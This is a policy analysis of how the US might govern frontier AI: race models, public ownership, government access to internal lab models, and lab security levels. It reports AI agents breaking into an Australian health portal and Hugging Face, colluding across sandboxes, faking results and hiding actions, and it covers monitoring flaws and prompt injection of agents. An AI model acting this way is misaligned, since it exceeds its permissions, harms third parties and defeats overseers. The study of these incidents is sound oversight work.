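Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the shared loss is 10. A careful country has a 25 percent chance of winning against one that accelerates. If both are careful, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. If only the United States accelerates, it can expect 75 percent of 100 plus 25 percent of 20, minus 10, which is 70, while China can expect 30. The table gives the American payoff first.

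| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **United States accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 10 or 20 more by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each. They could have had 60 each if neither had accelerated.

Now raise the shared cost to 30. A country that accelerates alone gets 50, which is less than the 60 it would get if both stayed careful, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too, because it gets 30 instead of 10. Cooperation is therefore stable only if each side can trust the other. In general, the dilemma exists when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here the left side is 0.25 times 80, or 20, so the dilemma disappears when the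 cost passes 20.

A second version lets the countries invest over repeated rounds until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. In this version, restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer. With a cost of 10 and a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, countries that commit to one pace will both stay careful if that earns each of them at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance falls to 50 percent, each must earn at least 10 more.

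The model assumes from the start that governments control the pace, so it does not show that a national project would cause a race. That assumption fits a national project better than it fits the United States today, where the companies set the pace. A project could therefore help by giving Washington enough control over the pace to make promises it could keep. But it could also do harm if Congress announced that it was racing to AGI. Beijing might conclude that Americans expected the winner to gain far more than the loser, and a larger gap between those payoffs makes the dilemma worse. Abraham and colleagues add that cooperation depends on verification, and that countries may in reality disagree about the risks or gain from coming second.

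This model omits a country's option to attack the other side's project. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of the same rivalry, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases its case against a national project on this incentive. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that China would try to stop the United States from building a system that could dominate it or escape everyone's control. China could steal information, corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or eventually bomb the data centre itself. The United States could do the same to China. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it can deter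 both sides, as nuclear weapons do. To keep it stable, they want countries to make their red lines clear and build data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. A government can count missile silos from space, but it can't see from a satellite whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The victim of an attack might also have copies of the weights elsewhere, and would have strong reason to retaliate. Nor does the threat of sabotage depend on who owns the data centre. If OpenAI came close to a decisive lead, Beijing would have the same reason to attack it as it would a government project, although a secret national project would also send a clear signal of intent.

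Belfield makes a similar argument about adversaries but draws a different conclusion. A country that knows it will lose the race can accept the winner's dominance, make an agreement or threaten force. He thinks an allied partnership would make an agreement more likely, because its members would already need to tell each other when a training run was starting and how much computing power it would use. They could pass some of this information on to China. He also warns that secrecy has caused needless races before. In the 1950s American officials feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed.

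### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has also put this choice to people in an exercise called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. According to RAND, participants in this series play senior members of the National Security Council who must recommend a response to the president.

The participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American company claims that it has already achieved AGI and asks the government for direct support. Girven, also of RAND, says that each exercise lasts two hours and that participants have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. His totals for the series give an average of about 13 people per run.

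The participants disagreed about what AGI would give the country that built it first. Those who thought the lead would last wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The participants' estimates of how much time they had depended partly on how they defined AGI.

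They agreed more readily on practical matters. They wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself and to have a framework for working with the labs before a crisis. Many favoured more investment and looser energy rules. Some also suggested giving the labs access to classified data.

Six short discussions cannot predict what a real administration would do, and the scenario pushes people towards a race by opening with a Chinese crash programme. But they show how much would depend on claims that officials could not check. The participants had to decide whether the Chinese deadline was realistic and whether the American company was telling the truth. If they had launched a national project based on either claim, they might have started a race over a capability that nobody had.

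### One project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, weighed the same choice in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). Merging the labs would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China, and they were unsure which effect would be greater. They were also unsure whether a single project would be harder to steal from. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, which was the main reason they tentatively opposed it.

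If several labs have similar models, customers can switch between them, and each lab can expose a rival's dangerous or dishonest model. A single project has no such rival, so if its director secretly had the model trained to obey him instead of the law, there would be no lab with a comparable model that might detect the tampering or help others resist it. If the project were also secret, the people best able to notice would be the director's own subordinates.

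Supporters of centralization reply that power is already concentrated. Belfield observes that only four or five of the largest technology companies, and the labs that rely on them for computing, can work at the frontier. No one elected their executives. He admits that going from about four projects to one would concentrate power further and make development more bureaucratic and less varied. Aschenbrenner answers that the alternative is a private company with the same power and fewer restraints.

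That reply is strongest if one company would otherwise pull far ahead, and weaker while several labs remain close, as they did in 2026. A government also already commands the army, the police and the courts' power to punish, so giving it sole control of the best AI creates a danger that no single company poses in the same way. The Pentagon and Anthropic could argue in public over how the armed forces might use Anthropic's models only because the company was separate from the government.

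Safeguards could reduce this danger but not remove it. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave strategy to other officials, so that it did not become a second centre of political power. But the board would then have no say if a president wanted to use a technically safe model against his opponents. Senate confirmation would not guarantee the independence of her board or Sanders's commission either, since Trump removed two Senate-confirmed FTC commissioners in 2025. A president would find it harder to dismiss Belfield's foreign partners, but their strongest response would be to leave a project whose data centres were all in the United States.

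### The five questions under state direction or ownership

The national project and the allied partnership would move decisions about the models into government. Public equity would mostly change who receives the money, and could affect the models only through the powers of shareholders and directors.

| | National project | Allied partnership | Public equity (Sanders's bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Congress, mainly through contracts with companies | Member governments and private investors | Investors and customers, as now; shareholders also give up half the stock |
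| Who owns the model? | The government or its contractors, depending on the contracts | The members would have to agree; licensed bodies in each country might hold copies | The lab, with a public fund holding half its stock |
| Who may inspect it? | In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the board, auditors and a risk team | US security agencies guard the site; members see safety assessments | The commission learns what shareholders and directors learn |
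| Who may halt a release? | The board on safety grounds, or the president | Mainly the US government, after consulting the members | The lab's managers, unless the commission can block them through the board |
| Who decides military and intelligence use? | The president | Mainly the US government; members can object or leave | The government and the lab, through their contracts |

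## Can government know what the labs have built?

The four views depend on different guesses about how much officials can learn from outside a lab. If they can learn enough from testing, agreements that a lab is free to leave may be sufficient. Otherwise, the case for compulsion or public ownership is stronger. A good test can show officials what a model can do, but they also need to know what a lab's models have already done, and events in 2026 showed that the lab itself may not know this.

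### Models that only the staff can use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did not plan to release that model for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) uses this example to argue that companies increasingly keep their most capable systems in-house, where neither officials nor outside auditors can examine them.

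Some of the delay is routine, because engineers have to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at common tasks. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that the labs' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that pace, a model with a two-month lead would perform about 1.4 times as well as the best public one.

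Labs also have a commercial reason to delay releasing a model that speeds up AI research, because it is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot buy it. AI Frontiers expects the gap to grow for this reason. Competition discourages delay, since a lab that holds back its best model may lose customers to one that does not, but a lab with patient investors can do without customers for years. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has never released a model, so pre-release testing would have nothing to test there.

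The June 2026 order covers models that a developer plans to share with outside partners. It also lets officials and a developer determine whether a model "under development" qualifies, but the America First Policy Institute says it is unclear whether the government could test the model at that stage. The Commerce Department's export letter that month had a similar gap, because it named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June. Under the letter's terms, a foreign employee who could not use Mythos 5 could still use a better model.

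The institute proposes three remedies. Agencies could interpret the order's existing wording to give them access to internal models, the president could require companies to hand such models over for testing, or companies could report on them, perhaps monthly. The reports would include test scores, the computing power devoted to internal use and known security weaknesses. In each case the duty would begin when a model matched or beat the company's own best on the government's classified cyber tests.

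That trigger would stop a company from avoiding scrutiny by saying it did not intend to release a particular version. But labs improve their models constantly, so they could also have to make a new submission every few weeks, and the agencies would need enough testers to keep up. Monthly reports would take less work, but officials would rely on the lab's own measurements. The institute does not name the law that would let a president compel access.

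AI Frontiers makes a similar request and answers the objection that a government should not inspect something a company does not sell. It compares AI labs to biological laboratories, which must follow safety rules when they handle dangerous pathogens, whether or not they sell a product. The comparison is fair for a model that can break into networks or help design a weapon, but it does not justify inspecting every experiment a lab runs.

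Some labs have voluntarily given outsiders access to their internal models. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can act on their own, published a study of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases faking results or hiding what they had done. This is the best evidence that voluntary access can extend beyond finished products. However, METR is a private group, xAI was not among the four companies, and the study could not show how the agents would behave later.

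### What Washington was equipped to find out

Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in November 2025. They found that voluntary sharing with the government had worked so far but was uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the American and British institutes early access to their main models, but the documents that Google and xAI published with their latest models did not mention sharing information with the government. Both companies have since signed testing agreements with CAISI, which narrows that gap.

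Egan and colleagues were more worried about what would happen as the models became more dangerous, because a company that searches hard for risks can look worse than one that keeps quiet. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when told to show initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. In later tests, several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Egan and colleagues also cite a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer against helping the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation.

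They wanted officials to plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary sharing broke down, rather than require it immediately. They also wanted Congress to protect employees who report serious dangers. Existing whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and an engineer who discovers an alarming ability in an internal model may have no crime to report. The new protections could give officials a source inside the lab without an inspector, but only if somebody there had noticed the problem.

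CAISI's funding was between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025. Egan and colleagues proposed $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. Even with this larger budget, they assumed an average salary of $190,000, less than the $200,000 to $370,000 plus stock that OpenAI was then advertising for a job on its own evaluation team.

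A year later, the proposed budgets for CAISI were larger, but its actual budget had not visibly grown. More money would let CAISI hire people who can interpret test results, but it would not give them the right to see a model that a lab had not offered.

For emergencies, Egan and colleagues wanted agencies to agree first on what counts as an AI incident, since attacks on AI systems, attacks that use them and failures of the systems themselves call for different responses. AI companies would help write federal plans for such incidents and rehearse them with officials. After an incident, a full-time review board that could subpoena companies would investigate. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how much a government might learn without these arrangements.

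### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. The dates below are Australian.

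| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
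| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate the incident as low impact, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

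The Australian government didn't hear about the breach for 12 weeks, because OpenAI took up to 55 days to find it and at least another 29 to report it. The company said it spent the time between finding and reporting the breach "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Officials then took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

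The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patient records. The government also checked three other Australian sites that OpenAI's models might have visited and found what appeared to be normal use of public information.

The 29-day delay is the easier problem to fix. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough" and that it should have informed the government even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to help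 develop procedures for disclosing such incidents. A 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to tell the government in mid-August, if the law covered a breach this minor.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 55 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach in its records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia did not notice the intrusion either, and that Albanese said the government would investigate why. A pre-release evaluation would have come too late, because the agent broke in during an internal test of an unreleased model.

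The Australian response also supports what Egan and colleagues say about planning. Services Australia handled the email as it would a report of an ordinary software flaw. On 19 September, a minister's aide asked the agency's security chief whether he had contacted the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier that year. He had not, and the aide suggested doing so soon because people would ask when the institute had been told.

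### Hugging Face

OpenAI was searching its old records because of a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. The dates given below for the attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

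| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| The two months before the attack | OpenAI's agents break into several systems, including computers inside OpenAI, without anyone realizing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July and August | Three outside researchers spend a total of six days at OpenAI's offices |
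| 26 August | The researchers and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| November | OpenAI announces four outside assessors for its internal models |

Here too, the lab was late to learn what its models had done. Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If a government had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents were under control, OpenAI would probably have given an honest but wrong answer.

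OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company limited it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. This excluded the Medicare breach, which happened about three weeks before the attack. OpenAI had documented that breach two weeks before METR published its 91-page report, but the Australian government still did not know about it. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth.

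More access would have solved only part of the investigators' problem. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and METR's chief scientist said these agents tended to believe the rogue agents' own explanations. Any government inspector would face the same difficulty. A legal right to read 70,000 messages is of limited use to an agency that lacks the people or reliable tools to read them.

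METR and Redwood had broader access in a separate pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose what it removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

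Labs have a legitimate reason for some of these limits, since an evaluator who moves to a competitor could take trade secrets along. The terms OpenAI announced in November go beyond protecting trade secrets. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, may speak to during its four months inside the company. OpenAI must approve in advance the models, documents and researchers that another assessor, Transluce, can see. METR's review will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but most of these limits appear in the announcements themselves.

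The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US federal officials and industry experts, shows what a stronger investigator could add. In 2023 hackers backed by the Chinese state got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft published a wrong explanation of how it had happened. The board investigated and blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. Egan and colleagues point out that the board relied on voluntary cooperation, and that telecommunications companies became reluctant to share information in its next major inquiry. They therefore want the AI version to have subpoena power, along with liability protections to encourage companies to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025.

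### Britain's evaluator

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in building a state evaluator without owning any labs or passing a law to compel their cooperation. The evaluator, UK AISI, began in November 2023, belongs to the science and technology department, and has more than 100 technical staff. Egan and colleagues put its budget for fiscal year 2026 at $88 million, after initial funding of $134 million. This budget lets it employ specialists in hacking, biology and other fields, and run long tests that a small office could not afford.

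The institute was slow to gain access to the labs' models. Politico reported in April 2024, months after the leading labs had agreed to government testing, that most of them had still not let the institute test models before release. By that December it had tested OpenAI's o1 before launch. The institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 advanced models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it had examined. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a method that worked on one model for a wide range of harmful biological questions, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that work with the British and American institutes helped them find weaknesses in their defences.

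The institute's tests of Mythos Preview are probably the best argument for this partnership model. The institute had no share in Anthropic and no power over the release, yet it confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking and was open about the limits of its tests. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, but it had stopped publishing its evaluations, so the public learned much less from its work.

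The institute still depends on the labs for nearly everything it tests, apart from open-weight models. A company decides when to provide a closed model, which safeguards to remove and how much information to give about its training. The institute cannot test a model that the company does not mention. It also depends on Washington, since the June directive applied to British government testers as it did to other foreigners.

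### What each view can claim

Defenders of voluntary cooperation can point out that private companies uncovered both incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI found and reported the Medicare breach. Four labs also let METR study their internal models, and UK AISI's work shows that a skilled evaluator can produce useful, independent results with the labs' consent. This evidence is stronger for testing what models can do than for reporting incidents, where the company decides how much to search, whom to tell and when.

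Supporters of a negotiated bargain can argue that the Hugging Face investigation went wrong because OpenAI set the investigation's terms after the attack, when a broad inquiry could have embarrassed the company most. A contract signed beforehand could have guaranteed access to the full two months of records. But the government would need to offer something in return, and Safe Superintelligence may not want anything the government has.

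A law could have shortened the 29-day delay and lifted the one-week limit without OpenAI's consent. It could also require a lab to disclose a model it never plans to sell. Both are strong arguments for binding control, and Kwon's support for mandatory reporting makes the first less controversial. But inspectors would have struggled to find the Medicare breach before OpenAI did, since they would have had to pick it out from billions of runs.

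The events give only limited support to public ownership. OpenAI owned the models and the records and still missed both incidents at first, and a state owner would start with the same problem. The state would not have to ask a company for access, but a classified project would have its own reasons to hide an embarrassing breach from Congress or from the foreign government whose website its agents had entered.

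A year-long audit could settle much of this disagreement. Inspectors with full access to several labs would list every advanced internal model and every serious incident they could find, then check which of these the labs had already reported to the government, and when. They would also test some models when staff first got access and again just before release. If the labs had reported nearly everything promptly and the early tests found nothing that the later ones missed, voluntary access would be enough. If the labs had left out serious incidents or used dangerous models for months without telling anyone, Congress would have good reason to compel disclosure.

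The inspectors might also find incidents that the labs had missed. In that case the most urgent need would be better ways to monitor AI agents, whoever owned them. OpenAI has started reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which may turn up more missed incidents. But it is reviewing its own records, so outsiders cannot tell from the results whether it has left anything out.

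## Can private labs be secured against foreign states?

OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover that its own agent had broken into an Australian health portal. A foreign intelligence service would try harder than that agent to stay hidden, and would be after something far more valuable. Supporters of all four views need to address this threat. Testing agreements, bargains and licences lose much of their value if another state can copy a model and run it without safeguards, and a national project would put everything worth stealing in one place.

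### What a foreign state would want

The weights are the most obvious target. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would still need a lot of chips to run it.

Training methods are harder to guard than model weights, because an engineer can remember an important idea and pass it on. A rival can also use stolen methods to build its next model, whereas stolen weights give it only one model that soon falls behind.

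A lab's staff know its methods and control access to the weights, so a foreign intelligence service may try to bribe them, threaten their relatives or get its own people hired. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites North Koreans who got American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's computers running so that the worker seems to be logging in from there.

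AI agents create a newer kind of insider risk. A lab's agents can write code and use internal systems, so a foreign intelligence service that plants instructions in something an agent reads may get help from inside the network without recruiting anyone. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents have an employee's broad access but can act on a far larger scale. In the two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into computers inside the company without anyone noticing.

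Finally, a lab has to protect its data centres. An attacker who can't steal a model might still damage the power supply or corrupt a training run.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out a scale of security levels for protecting model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation, at most |
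|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million, ten experts and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking units on a routine operation | $10 million, 100 people and a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion, 1,000 people and several years |

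To move up the scale, a lab gives fewer people access to the weights and adds defences that still work if others fail. One such defence limits how fast data can leave the servers. A connection capped at one megabyte per second can carry about 300 pages of text each second, but copying a one-terabyte file over it would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A patient thief could take the file in small pieces over several months, so the lab also has to watch for unusual traffic.

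Another defence, confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a sealed part of the chip that runs only approved software. Even an administrator with full control of the server should then be unable to read them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) noted that some new AI chips could do this, but that nobody had yet made it work across the huge clusters that frontier models need.

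The labs' public commitments fall well short of SL5. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 protections to its leading models since May 2025. These protections aim to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targets the company. xAI has claimed only that it can stop a motivated thief without state backing. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale, and recommends SL2 for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. SL4 is a target for future models and doesn't describe Google's present security.

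No frontier lab is publicly known to have passed an independent assessment at SL4 or SL5. Nobody can certify a lab at SL5 yet, because RAND is still working out the detailed requirements with labs, government security experts and academics.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active help from the national security agencies. A lab that began in 2026 would therefore reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest.

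They give three reasons why SL5 needs the government. First, SL5 requires isolated facilities at protected sites and counterintelligence officers who can spot a foreign recruitment attempt, and a company can't supply these by itself. Second, companies have too little reason to pay for SL5, because each extra layer of protection costs more than the last while most of the benefit goes to the public. Third, only governments can negotiate security rules with other governments.

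The second reason is that labs have too little incentive to protect their weights, even though the largest technology companies could afford a great deal of security. A lab that slowed down to do so would bear all of the loss from the delay, but only part of the harm if a hostile state stole the weights and used them in a cyberattack.

### What happened in other industries

Nuclear plants, hospitals and electricity companies have faced the same problem, and Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States got them to spend more on security. They compared eight sets of rules, though they count seven: one each for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and cloud services sold to the government, and two for defence contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few of the interviewees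 worked at AI labs, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

The researchers could not tell which rules produced the best security, because companies publish so little about how well their defences work. They did find several ways in which rules fail:

- The electricity industry had voluntary standards for decades, and some companies ignored them. Congress let the industry's standards body penalize violators in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.
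- The health department had 30 percent fewer investigators in 2023 than in 2010, while the number of data breaches rose sharply.
- Officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and Congress let the whole programme lapse in 2023.
- The government was so slow to approve cloud services that some agencies used unapproved ones.

They then set out four options for AI. The ratings in the table are their own judgments.

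| Option | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary help from the government | No one | Low | Very low |

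Mitch and colleagues think strict legal standards make sense if AI could cause a catastrophe and lighter arrangements may be enough if the risks are more modest, but they don't choose between the two. Only legal standards would cover a lab that doesn't want to take part, and a thief would look for the lab with the weakest defences.

The second option has a practical problem. The researchers suggest that models handling Secret or Top Secret data should come from developers with protection equivalent to SL5. If SL5 is at least five years away, the government would have to keep every frontier model away from that data until about 2031 or accept a lower standard. The government seems likely to accept the lower standard, since OpenAI's models already run at Los Alamos.

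### How experts ranked the options

Gekker and colleagues asked specialists which security projects mattered most. They held five scoping interviews and listed 60 ideas. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more ideas and scored each for importance. Seven others then estimated how hard each project would be.

Public-private partnerships came sixth for importance, with 38.5 points. The top two projects were a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI, with 46.89, and government sharing of threat intelligence with the labs, with 46.75. Background checks for lab staff scored 24.2. Participants disagreed about background checks more than about partnerships or intelligence sharing, and about as much as they did about the deterrence strategy.

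The exact order means little. The researchers converted marks of one to five into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a five counts ten times as much as a four. If one of the 14 participants had given partnerships a four instead of a five, the average would have fallen by at least six points and partnerships would have dropped out of the top ten.

Partnerships scored much lower on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. A website of security resources scored highest, although participants thought it far less important than partnerships. This measure is a reasonable guide for a small organization looking for useful work, but not for a government deciding how to stop foreign spies.

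Some of the authors have a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which tests labs' security, and two of them are founders who own shares. They disclose that the recommendations on testing, auditing and partnerships could expand Irregular's market. Its researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The interests matter most for the recommendations to buy more testing and auditing, and hardly at all for intelligence sharing, which only governments can provide.

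### Sharing secret warnings

Intelligence agencies can warn engineers who lack clearances with a "tearline", a short version of a secret report that leaves out the source. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a campaign of fake emails aimed at AI labs:

1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline and sends it to one lead agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to the labs' security teams.
3. The teams search their own systems and report what they find, including when they find nothing.
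4. The lead agency removes the labs' names, combines the reports and sends them back to the intelligence agencies.
5. Labs that found signs of an attack get more details.

The fourth step also helps the government, because an attack that looks minor at one lab may turn out to be part of a campaign against all of them. But the reports have to tell companies something useful. One industry expert told the researchers that officials send too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere, such as suspicious internet addresses, and too little about which states are targeting them and how hard those states are trying. An executive needs to know about that threat when deciding whether to pay for SL4.

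Gekker and colleagues propose a permanent organization through which AI companies would exchange warnings, like the ones banks and hospitals have. It might help, but the labs would have to want it, and in a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, only 17 percent of security staff named such organizations as their main source of threat information.

The government can also test a lab's defences by attacking it with the lab's permission. Commercial testers typically spend two to three months on a job, but a team from the cyber agency CISA once spent eight months inside a federal agency's network, imitating a foreign state. Some government teams can also use secret intelligence about how real attackers work. Labs may hesitate to let officials attack their networks, so Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the lab's defenders watch each step. CISA lost some of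 these testers to budget cuts in early 2025, which limits the help it can offer.

### Who should pay

Gekker and colleagues think companies should not bear the full cost of protection that mainly benefits the country. The government could pay for shared secure facilities, give tax breaks, or promise to buy from labs that reach a given security level. It could also require every lab to meet the same minimum standard, so that none falls behind by spending more on security than its rivals. Gekker and colleagues want commitments that outlast an administration, since reaching SL5 would take longer than a presidential term.

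Subsidies make sense for security projects that no lab would take on alone, such as an isolated data centre with military guards. They are harder to justify for ordinary precautions that also protect a company's trade secrets. A minimum security standard for all domestic labs would remove much of the disadvantage of being more careful than competitors, without public money, although a foreign lab with weaker security could still move faster.

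### The case for military-grade security

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, make the most alarming claims about the labs' present defences. They conclude that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has access to people or systems inside them. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab staff, former intelligence officers and special forces soldiers, and visited data centres.

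Lab insiders told Harris and Harris in an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a workplace joke that the lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. Others said executives had dismissed employees' security concerns. Harris and Harris also worry about the many Chinese nationals on research teams, whose families Beijing can pressure, and about data-centre parts made in China that could contain hidden access points.

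Most of this evidence comes from people the report does not name, and the public version is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check it. Parts of the public record support it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for the benefit of China, and hackers got into OpenAI's internal systems in 2023. Neither case involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying its models through distillation, which suggests that those labs don't have the weights, though Chinese intelligence could have stolen them without sharing them. Harris and Harris concede that most labs have improved since 2024. Their evidence justifies serious concern and a proper investigation, but it doesn't justify saying "almost certainly" about every lab.

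Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, relies heavily on these findings, so his article does not confirm them independently. He repeats the claim that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. To this he adds a proposal for a three-tier system. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to test them and disclose the results, and the state would enforce secrecy around the weights and new methods. The most dangerous models would go into data centres that the government audits. Staff would need clearances and continuing security training, and new legislation would be needed to treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

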